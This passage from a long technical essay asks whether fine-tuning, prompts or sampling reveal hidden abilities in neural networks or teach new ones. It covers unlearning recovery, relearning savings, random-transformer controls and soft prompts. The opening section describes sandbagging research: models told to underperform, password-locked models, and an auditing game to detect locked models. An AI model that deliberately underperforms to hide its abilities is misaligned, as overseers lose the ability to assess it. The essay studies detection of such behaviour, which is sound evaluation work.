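Chance also matters when there are few training examples. In a related experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues told models to answer badly and then fine-tuned them on four correct answers. Over five runs, Qwen3-32B averaged 63.6% on MMLU after full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The probability of unlocking a hidden ability therefore depends on how it was hidden, the fine-tuning method, the examples and chance, so no single figure from experiments with deliberately hidden abilities will apply to a new case.

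Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether trying to unlock models could reveal which ones were locked. One team prepared five models, some locked and some not, and another team had to tell them apart. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task fully restored every locked model's performance. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not remove the locks. Fine-tuning on the test task also improved some models without a lock, and the second team classified only two of the five correctly. An improvement was therefore weak evidence of a deliberate lock. It could still be evidence of a latent ability, because a model without a lock may have abilities it seldom uses.

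### Testing on facts that the training data cannot contain

In most of these experiments, the fine-tuning examples showed how to do the task, so in a natural case they might have taught it to the model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that largely avoids this problem. The test checks whether unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, removes the knowledge or only hides it.

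They use a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's final weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if it had originally learned 1949. The weights and the answer then have zero mutual information, which means that knowing the weights would not help anyone guess the answer.

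The test works as follows:

1. Collect facts that do not help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

The correct answers to the held-out questions must already have been in the weights, as with the biomedical codes that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi held back. The training questions only made the model more likely to give those answers.

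Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, mainly to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested the models on historical dates, general exam questions and specialist science. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the held-out accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. This ratio includes lucky guesses, but 88% is far above what guessing alone could explain. With four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25%, which is a third of the original's score if the original scored 75%.

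One check used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these facts was fine-tuned on some of the birth years and reached at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above chance. For this type of fact, P(unlocking | ability absent) is therefore close to zero, and success is very strong evidence of prior knowledge. The real facts are less independent, since general knowledge can narrow down a date, but this is unlikely to account for such high recovery.

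In another experiment, the researchers ensured that the facts survived unlearning. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth years until it reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. This recovery was about as complete as it could be, since accuracy had been 82% on similar birth years that the model was supposed to keep.

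Deeb and Roger also taught the birth years to the whole network and then applied the usual unlearning. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, so facts the model had recently learned through fine-tuning were apparently easier to erase than facts from pretraining. Knowledge that researchers plant by fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to knowledge from pretraining.

The test could also miss facts that are hidden separately in a network, because training on some might not release the others. It does not suit skills such as base-8 addition, because training examples that show how to carry will help with the held-out sums too.

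### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden knowledge with knowledge a model never acquired. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on all the data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might concern hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They also used circuit-breaking to suppress knowledge of the subject in the model trained on all the data. The filtered and suppressed models performed about equally poorly on ordinary tests of the subject.

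When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on text about the removed subject, the suppression soon failed, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the suppressed models withstood.

A second comparison is more useful here because the training text could not have taught the subject. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on general encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the subject. The suppressed models quickly regained their knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. Unlocking was therefore likely when the knowledge was present and very unlikely when it was absent, which gives a high likelihood ratio. However, the unrelated training worked by disturbing a fragile form of suppression. A model that fails at base-8 sums only because decimal sums are more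 familiar has no such suppression to disturb, so training it on encyclopaedia articles would probably not help.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they understood enough to use facts they lacked. Elliott's definition of awareness requires only having the relevant concepts, so under it the models might count as aware of many possibilities they had no information about.

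Filtered and suppressed models can still differ slightly in their behaviour before further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of that difference. They pretrained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Finally, they trained both on Korean, and the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

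A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying itself therefore did not speed up learning, so the formerly bilingual model must have kept something in its weights that its outputs did not show. The result was the same when the hidden skill was multiplication and division and the visible one was addition and subtraction.

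This experiment confirms Donoway and colleagues' point that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning. It also supports using the speed of learning to tell them apart, if a comparable network without the ability is available. It does not show how much of the ability survived. The formerly bilingual model may have kept all its Korean, or only enough vocabulary and grammar to make relearning quick.

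### Savings in relearning

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied human memory in a similar way in the 1880s. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how much less work it took to learn them again. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his measure, called savings, as

savings = (*L* − *Lₜ*) ÷ *L*

where *L* is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn the list at first and *Lₜ* is the amount needed to relearn it after a delay *t*. If a list takes 20 repetitions at first and 12 the next week, the savings are (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.4, or 40%. A perfectly remembered list gives savings of 1, and a list that takes as long as it did originally gives 0. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them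 after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. The results were similar to the original ones.

Ebbinghaus had recorded *L*, but nobody has a record of the first learning for an ability that a network may have picked up in pretraining. Deeb and Roger object to measuring relearning time because, without a baseline, the number of steps does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. A baseline can be measured on a network that never learned the material, but it depends on which network is used.

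In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used an unlearning method to suppress the medical knowledge of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text the model needed to match an ordinary model again, and did the same for three models whose pretraining data they had filtered. The savings in the last column are calculated by treating each filtered model as the first learner.

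| Filtering of the comparison model's data | Text it needed, relative to the suppressed model | Savings of the suppressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical documents removed | 1.5 times as much | 33% |
| Medical words visible, but not used as training targets | 3 times as much | 67% |
| Medical words replaced by a blank marker | 13 times as much | 92% |

The suppressed model is the same in every row, but its savings range from 33% to 92% because the comparison models differ in how much medicine they could learn. Removing whole documents leaves medical phrases scattered through the remaining documents, so the first comparison model had probably learned some medicine. A researcher who assumed it had learned none would underestimate how much the suppressed model had kept.

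Before the extra training, the suppressed model also predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. Once training began, it improved almost at once, while they improved gradually. Initial performance alone would have suggested that it had the least medical knowledge of the four models.

Slow learning can also have causes other than ignorance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion parameters, this model later needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an ordinary model. A second model, pretrained without the documents but not made worse, needed 0.10 million. With the second model as the baseline, the savings are about −19. Neither model had received normal training on the removed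 documents, yet the first needed about 20 times as much text, so interference with learning must explain much of the gap. If such interference can slow a network that lacks an ability, it might also slow one that has it, and slow learning would then wrongly suggest that the ability was absent.

These comparisons concern whole subjects. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for individual facts, using invented facts and a small Qwen model. Each fact had three versions of its history, in separate copies of the model:

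- One copy learned the fact.
- Another saw the same names and possible answers equally often, but never the fact itself.
- The last learned a wrong answer to the same question.

All the copies then learned roughly 3,000 other facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. When Zhou taught the original facts again, the copies that had learned them before improved faster than those that had only seen the names and answers. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the effect. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning a completely new fact.

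The copies that had learned the facts had not fully forgotten them, so they had a small lead when relearning began, but their advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for it. The advantage is modest compared with the recovery of the password-locked models, which often needed only one example. A lock leaves most of the ability intact, whereas learning thousands of other facts partly overwrites the old ones. An average saving of 18% is also weak evidence about any single fact.

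*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the savings test to speech models trained on one language and then another. It then swaps groups of layers between these models and comparison models and measures relearning again. The swaps can narrow down which layers make relearning faster, but not what those layers represent.

Savings are evidence that something remains from earlier learning, but awareness requires more than that. A person may relearn a list unusually fast even though she could not recall or recognise any of it beforehand. On Steele and Stefánsson's definition, she was unaware of the items until she saw them again, because she could not have used them in a decision without that evidence. The same may be true of a network with savings in Korean or medicine.

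### From planted abilities to natural ones

A password-locked model has its hidden ability in an unusually complete form. It already uses the ability to answer prompts that contain the password, so the ability is encoded before fine-tuning. In the disputed natural cases, the ability is clearly reachable through fine-tuning but may not be encoded beforehand. Experiments with planted locks therefore show how often fine-tuning uncovers a finished procedure, but not how often it can assemble one from parts.

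The strong behaviour is probably also easier to bring out than a natural latent ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained it deliberately, just before or during the locking, so it may be more prominent than an ability the model picked up from a few manuals in pretraining. The lock can also be a simple rule about the password, whereas a natural ability might be hidden for reasons that vary with the context. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The small models that learned their functions under a lock from the start reduce the worry about recent training, but they too had a password, so their lock could still be a simple rule.

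These differences matter most when fine-tuning fails. In the earlier example, fine-tuning on ten sums unlocked base-8 addition in 90% of networks that had the ability and taught it to 30% of networks that did not. Failure then has a probability of 10% if the ability is present and 70% if it is absent, so a researcher who began at even odds would put the chance that it is present at 1 in 8, or about 13%. If the 90% came from planted abilities and the true figure for natural ones is 50%, that chance rises to 5 in 12, or about 42%, and the failure is only weak evidence that the ability is absent.

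One method's failure to recover a hidden ability is also weak evidence that another method will fail. In 2025, steering did not recover the multiple-choice answers of password-locked models. A year later, a different form of steering recovered nearly all the lost performance in two of those models, with unchanged weights.

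## Evidence from control networks that never learned the task

To estimate P(unlocking | ability absent), researchers need networks that cannot have had the ability. Models pretrained on filtered data may still have learned a little about the subject. A network with random weights is a stricter control because it has learned nothing.

### Random transformers

Most language models are transformers, which process text in three stages. An embedding layer assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to each token and each position. A stack of middle layers combines these vectors, using attention to move information between positions. An unembedding layer converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

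Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave the middle layers random weights, froze them, and trained only the embedding and unembedding layers. They tried this on four tasks:

- modular addition, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 198 and keeping the remainder after division by 199
- retrieval, which means finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence of up to 30 marker-value pairs
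- addition of two ten-digit decimal numbers, written with the last digit first
- parenthesis balancing, which means deciding whether every parenthesis in a sequence of up to 60 has a proper partner

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the number of entries in each vector.

| Task | Random middle layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random middle layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
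|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide random networks did all four tasks perfectly. They beat the fully trained network on parentheses, probably because it had poor training settings. They cannot have memorised the decimal sums, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and the networks trained on about ten million. The narrow random networks did worse on every task, although full training at the same width worked well for modular addition and parentheses.

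These results show that training a small part of a network can produce an ability that the rest of it never learned. Because the training used ten million examples, far more than light fine-tuning would, the results do not show how often ten examples would teach a random network to add.

Random networks are much worse than fully trained ones at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number to each of 262,144 pairs and trained networks of width 128 to remember the numbers. Fully trained networks stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter and recalled 80.5% of the numbers, compared with 0.41 bits and 4.5% for networks in which only the embedding and unembedding layers were trained. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 produced mostly grammatical but often incoherent text. It predicted the stories about as well as a fully trained network of width 32,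 which had less than a tenth as many trained parameters.

### Whether the random layers already had the ability

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before any training. The embedding layer only assigns a vector to each symbol and position, and the unembedding layer only reads the result, so the frozen layers between them must already perform the task on suitably encoded inputs. On this view, training finds the encoding. Zhong and Andreas call this *subspace selection*, because training confines the network's activity to a few dimensions in which the random layers happen to compute the right function.

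The measurements support part of this account. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the random network's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained network. Random transformers could also imitate other random networks whose vectors had up to about 12 entries, but the error rose sharply at 16 and 32 entries. The method seems to work only for computations that need few dimensions.

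The opposing view is that the trained layers supply the ability. In modular addition, training gave the embedding layer much of the solution by arranging the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going past 198 leads back to 0. The random layers still had to combine the two angles, so neither part did the whole task.

The older technique of *reservoir computing* shows how random layers can be useful without having learned the task. A fixed random network, the reservoir, mixes its inputs into many signals, and training adjusts only a simple readout that combines them. With enough different signals, some combination will often separate the cases that matter. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) put random layers between trained ones in translation networks. A German-English translator with two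 random layers out of eight scored 34.8 on BLEU, compared with 34.6 when they trained all eight, even though the random layers had learned no German.

When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding layer of random transformers, a setup close to reservoir computing, the networks got 0.4% of new modular sums and 27.3% of decimal sums right. Success on these tasks therefore depended on training the input embeddings as well as the unembedding layer.

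Whether or not a random transformer already has these abilities, success after this kind of training cannot distinguish a pretrained network that had learned the task from one that had not. If a random transformer has them, then so does almost every wide transformer, and finding them in a pretrained model tells us nothing about what that model learned. If it lacks them, then it gains them when its outer layers are trained, so success doesn't show that a network had them before.

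Training succeeded consistently from the ten random starts, and ten successes in ten attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 74%. Even if the same training always worked on networks that had learned the task, the likelihood ratio for a success would be at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. A researcher who began at even odds that a network had learned the task should therefore raise that probability to no more than about 57%.

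### A prompt for every smooth function

An ability that appears after a new soft prompt is not a safer sign of elicitation than one that appears after fine-tuning, even though prompting leaves all the weights unchanged. Soft prompts consist of freely chosen vectors instead of words. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that, with probability 1, a transformer with a single attention layer and random weights can approximate any Hölder function as closely as desired when given suitable soft prompts.

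A Hölder function is one whose outputs cannot differ much when its inputs are close together. Formally, there are fixed numbers *L* and *α*, with *α* above 0 and at most 1, such that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖^*α*

for all inputs *x* and *x*′. The theorem covers inputs from a bounded smooth surface, such as a sphere.

The proof starts from a standard way of estimating a function from samples, the Nadaraya-Watson kernel estimator. Given sample inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with known outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, it estimates the output at a new input *x* as a weighted average of the known outputs. The weight on sample *i* is

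exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² ÷ 2*h*²)

where *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose a function equals 2 at input 0 and 6 at input 1, and *h* is 0.5. At input 0.25 the weights are 0.88 and 0.32, so the estimate is (0.88 × 2 + 0.32 × 6) ÷ (0.88 + 0.32), or about 3.1.

An attention layer also computes a weighted average. It gives each prompt vector a score that depends on the input, takes the exponential of the score as a weight, and averages values that it reads from the vectors. Hsu and Lai choose one prompt vector per sample so that the two averages match:

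1. They expand the squared distance in the kernel weight. The part that contains only ‖*x*‖² is the same for every sample, so it cancels from the average. What remains is *x*·*x*ᵢ ÷ *h*² − ‖*x*ᵢ‖² ÷ 2*h*², which is linear in *x*, as an attention score can be.
2. They require prompt vector *i* to produce exactly this score, and to produce *y*ᵢ as its value. For inputs with three coordinates, these requirements amount to five linear equations.
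3. They solve the equations. A prompt vector of width 256 has 256 unknowns, and with random Gaussian weights the five equations are independent with probability 1, so a solution exists.
4. They add a constant *β* to the score of every prompt vector. The input also attends to itself, which the kernel estimator does not do, and the constant shrinks the relative weight of that unwanted term by a factor of *e*^*β*.

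The estimate improves with more samples. For inputs on the surface of a sphere and *α* = 1, the average squared error falls roughly as 1 ÷ √*n*, so making the prompt four times as long roughly halves the error. In Hsu and Lai's experiments on a sphere, the prompted random network was almost indistinguishable from the kernel estimator.

The same construction would make a random network add octal digits. Its prompt would have 64 vectors, one for each ordered pair of digits from 0 to 7, each carrying the correct sum. With a small *h*, the input 3 and 5 would put nearly all the weight on the vector for that pair, and the network would return octal 10. The whole addition table is in the prompt, and the network only compares the input with the entries. Such a prompt is the same as the French-English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues excluded as unreasonable.

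The existence of a soft prompt that produces an ability therefore cannot show that the network already had that ability. For functions of this kind, such a prompt exists for almost every random network, so its existence is about equally likely whether or not the network had learned the task. A different set of 64 vectors would make the same network add in base 9, or follow any wrong rule for adding two digits.

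A search can fail even when a working prompt exists. When Hsu and Lai also randomised the embedding and decoding layers, gradient training did not produce a useful prompt, but the prompt they calculated directly still worked. They attribute the failure to numerical problems in training.

The theorem covers only a network that has one attention layer, lacks the other parts of a full transformer, and maps a single input to a single number. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) study transformers that map sequences to sequences, and construct datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise with a soft prompt of any length. A prompt therefore cannot make every network perform every task, but it can add many abilities that a researcher might mistake for latent ones.

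### Reprogramming an image classifier

In an earlier demonstration, described in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them do unrelated tasks without changing any weights. They placed a small picture in the centre of a large image and trained only the coloured frame around it, which was the same for every picture. For one task, the small picture contained between one and ten squares, and the first ten categories stood for the ten counts, so the answer "ostrich" meant ten squares.

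The networks counted the squares correctly 97.6% to almost 100% of the time. With another frame, they recognised 95% to 98% of handwritten digits. They were just as accurate after Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every digit in the same way, which destroyed any resemblance to a photograph. So the networks' knowledge of what things look like does not explain the result.

The frame cannot do the task by itself either. In a purely linear network, it would add a fixed amount to each category's score, whatever the picture showed. The network has to combine the frame and the picture nonlinearly, so the ability comes from both the frame and the network.

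Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit task on untrained versions of the six networks. One reached 93% accuracy, but the others reached only 10% to 45%, and guessing would give 10%. The researchers concluded that the original training mattered, although they suspected that badly scaled random weights might have caused the low scores.

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that scaling did matter. They passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network and used the results to set its normalisation layers, which keep signals within a workable range. They also blended each digit with the trained image instead of using the image as a frame. Five of their six untrained networks then recognised 89% to 92% of the digits, and the sixth recognised 72%. A control network can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what it has learned, which makes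 P(unlocking | ability absent) look too low.

Englert and Lazić also proved that an added input can reprogram certain two-layer networks with random weights. Some of the random units happen to push the output towards the right answer, and others push it away. The added input suppresses the unhelpful units, and the rest together produce the right answer. No unit had learned the task, and the added input depends on both the network and the task. In the same setting, they proved that long training on another task can make reprogramming impossible by leaving the units too similar for an input to select the helpful ones, so an ability can be easier to produce in a random network than in a trained one.

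### Controls for pretrained language models

The closest recent control for soft prompts uses small networks that predict coin flips. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias. The ideal predictor for such data keeps a probability for each bias and updates it by Bayes' rule, so it resembles the learner with a list of addition rules. The researchers then looked for prompts that would make the networks predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

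A prompt of six real coin flips cannot make a pretrained network predict the coin perfectly. After one head and five tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 25%, and after six tails 12.5%. A soft prompt of six vectors made the pretrained networks predict the coin almost perfectly, but soft prompts also turned untrained transformers into good predictors. Success with a soft prompt therefore doesn't show that the coin's bias was among the possibilities a network had learned.

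Genewein and colleagues also tried a target in which each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Pretraining had covered both biases, yet no soft prompt they trained made the network predict this mixture optimally, while changing the weights succeeded. Evidence in a prompt tends to concentrate the predictor on one bias, but this target requires it to keep assigning probability to both. A prompt can therefore fail even when a network has learned every component of a task.

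Results from these tiny networks may not carry over to large language models. The random versions of language models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested failed almost completely at school mathematics, so P(unlocking | ability absent) is probably very low for that task and those methods. But for parenthesis balancing with trained embeddings, the probability is close to 1. Estimating this probability therefore requires a control with the same task and the same kind of change.

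A random network is also the wrong control for some questions. In the base-8 case, it would almost certainly fail after ten examples because it has no decimal procedure to adapt. Its failure would therefore not rule out that a pretrained model had only adapted its decimal procedure to base 8. A better control would be a model pretrained on the same text with all octal arithmetic removed. That model could still add in decimal, so its success rate would be the right one to use in the likelihood ratio.

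### Counting the information in the change

The counting argument handles Hsu and Lai's theorem well. The octal table has 64 entries with 15 possible sums, so writing it down takes about 250 bits. A prompt of 64 vectors with 256 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, takes 262,144 bits. The prompt could hold the table about a thousand times over, so success is no evidence that the network already contained the table.

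However, the count must be in bits, because even a short soft prompt can be large. In a model of width 4,096, a single prompt vector takes 65,536 bits, more than the 61,000 bits of the 5,000-word Finnish dictionary. Twenty tokens of ordinary text from a 50,000-token vocabulary take only about 312 bits.

Counting can therefore separate elicitation from teaching when an ability's description is as long as the dictionary, but not when it is short. Parenthesis balancing is the hardest of Zhong and Andreas's tasks to classify.

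The parenthesis task has a vocabulary of only four symbols, so at width 1,024 the token embeddings and the unembedding have 4,096 parameters each. Training just these 8,192 parameters, with the position vectors and the 25 million parameters of the middle layers left random, still gave 100% accuracy. This looks like strong evidence that the random layers perform the computation. The sequences "(())" and "())(" contain the same symbols, but only the first is balanced. The trained embedding assigns the same vector to "(" wherever it appears, so only the frozen parts can register the order. The trained parameters are also too few to store a table of answers, since there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ balanced sequences of 60 parentheses.

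Yet the trained parameters have more than enough capacity to store the rule. A sequence *s* is balanced if repeatedly deleting every "()" leaves nothing. The Python line `while'()'in s:s=s.replace('()','')` does this deletion in 34 characters, or 272 bits. At 16 bits each, 8,192 parameters take 131,072 bits. Even at the 0.41 bits per parameter that Zhong and Andreas measured in their memory test, they would store about 3,400 bits. We therefore can't use the parameter count to rule out that training supplied everything specific to the task.

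The random layers may have contributed a general way of adding up inputs. A sequence of parentheses is balanced if a running total, with +1 for each opening parenthesis and −1 for each closing one, never falls below zero and ends at zero. Training can supply the +1 and −1 through the embeddings, and random attention can supply a rough running average because it spreads its weight fairly evenly over earlier positions. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain running sum in a separate test, the network still scored 97.3%. On this account, the random network already had a way to add values and training supplied the values, so the result combines elicitation and teaching.

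In terms of the four grades, parenthesis balancing was reachable in the random network, at least if training the outer layers counts as a light change. Whether it was encoded is much less clear. Training only the unembedding gave 92.3% accuracy, so the random layers' activity already carried considerable information about balance. But the running-sum network's score suggests that almost any network that combines its inputs would carry some of this information. The random network was not aware of balance as a possibility, since none of its weights distinguished this rule from the many others that training could have selected.

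The amount of training can distinguish a pretrained model from a random one even when the count of bits cannot. Zhong and Andreas trained their networks on about ten million parenthesis sequences. If a pretrained model balanced parentheses after ten examples, and random networks of the same design failed after the same training, the difference would have to come from pretraining. Pretraining might have supplied a complete procedure for matching parentheses, or only a good way of counting.

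## Evidence from prompts and repeated sampling

Researchers can test a model without changing its weights, either by changing the prompt or by sampling many answers to the same question. Any ability that appears must then come from the original weights, the prompt or luck, rather than from further training.

### Prompts that turn base models into assistants

A base model often makes a poor assistant because it continues a text instead of responding to it. Given a question, it may repeat the question or add more questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) overcame much of this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with one fixed prompt, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with polite, well-organised answers.

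They collected 1,000 test instructions and used OpenAI's models to score the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with the prompt and 3.33 with a bare template, while its fine-tuned assistant version averaged 4.67. With the prompt, the Mistral 7B base model also beat its fine-tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44, but the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly lower than its fine-tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47.

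The prompt has 1,011 tokens, or about 15,000 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000. That is a quarter of the size of the 5,000-word Finnish dictionary. The prompt cannot contain the facts needed to answer 1,000 varied questions, so the models must have learned most of them in pretraining. However, the scores partly reward presentation, which the prompt demonstrates directly.

Lin and colleagues also had the fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked the fine-tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

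This comparison may overstate the base model's ability, because at each position the base model is given everything the fine-tuned model has written so far. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and in a mathematical solution one of those could determine the method. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need fine-tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx later found that accuracy in mathematics keeps rising long after the style of the answers has settled, which supports this exception.

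### Examples with wrong labels

Worked examples in a prompt may teach a task or only indicate which task to do. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving the examples random labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt.

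Using random labels instead of correct ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often caused larger drops. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted labels directly.

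Random labels contain no information about which reviews are positive. If a model sorts reviews correctly after seeing randomly labeled examples in its prompt, it must have learned the difference earlier, so this is unusually good evidence that the prompt elicited an existing ability. The examples helped mainly by showing the topic, the possible answers and the format.

Later work showed that labels matter more than the averages suggest. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time. Min and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2022) reversed the labels and found substantially lower performance in classification. In their own tests, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, but still did better than with no examples. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) ran a similar test on examples with written reasoning. Reasoning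 from a different problem hurt performance badly, while wrong equations did less harm than expected.

### Learning from examples as selection

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of why models can learn from examples in a prompt. In their model of pretraining, each document has a hidden concept that governs how its text is ordered. In short biographies, for instance, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

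A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" triggers the same inference. The model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept that fits them, just as the learner with a list of addition rules settles on base 8. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible one, under certain conditions. The main one is that the concepts differ enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. The prompt is odd because real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name.

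This theory also explains why wrong labels do so little harm. The example texts are evidence about the concept, and a learner with no concept of reversed labels will treat wrong labels as noise.

However, the proof assumes that the right concept was in the family used for pretraining. The theory therefore describes how a prompt selects an existing concept, and does not cover prompts that add a new one. In a test with artificial text, Xie and colleagues pretrained small networks on documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose as they added examples of those concepts to the prompt, but a transformer failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from its pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models and uses it to explain both steering and learning from examples.

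### Tasks outside the pretraining set

With enough variety in pretraining, a transformer can solve tasks that it never met. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed this with linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input **x**, also eight numbers, and an output

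*y* = **w**·**x** + noise

Raventós and colleagues pretrained transformers on a fixed set of tasks, varied the number of tasks in the set, and tested the transformers on new tasks. In each task, the transformer had to predict the output for the next input.

They compared each transformer with two ideal learners. One has the full set of pretraining tasks and uses only those, like the learner with a list of addition rules. The other uses ridge regression, which allows every possible **w** but favours small values.

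A case with one number instead of eight shows the difference. Suppose the pretraining tasks were *w* = 1 and *w* = 4, and the prompt gives an output of 2 for input 1 and an output of 4 for input 2. The true value is clearly about 2. The learner with the list settles on *w* = 1, the nearer of its two options, and predicts 3 for input 3. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates

*w* = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 1.9

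and predicts 5.7, close to the right answer of 6.

Transformers pretrained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the learner with the list and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The main transformer had a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made it more like the learner with the list below the threshold, but more like ridge regression above it, even though using the list would have given a lower training error there. At 32,768 tasks, the transformer had seen each one roughly 3,900 times, so lack of exposure does not explain why it behaved more like ridge regression.

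Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain learning from a prompt. But ridge regression is also Bayesian inference, with a prior that covers every possible **w**. The result is therefore compatible with a fixed hypothesis space, as long as that space can be much larger than the set of pretraining tasks. The prompt did not have to add the new task, because the space produced by pretraining already included it.

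For this reason, the absence of a task from the pretraining data is weak evidence that a model was unaware of it. A model pretrained on sums in bases 2, 5, 7, 10 and 16 might learn to carry at whatever number fits the examples. It could then add in base 8 even if no training text had used that base, and ten worked sums would only indicate which base to use.

The experiment does not show how far a language model's space extends. All the tasks were linear, so success on new linear tasks is no reason to expect the same transformer to fit a curve. Raventós and colleagues also note that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so it is hard to tell whether a language model is above the threshold.

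### What a prefix can change

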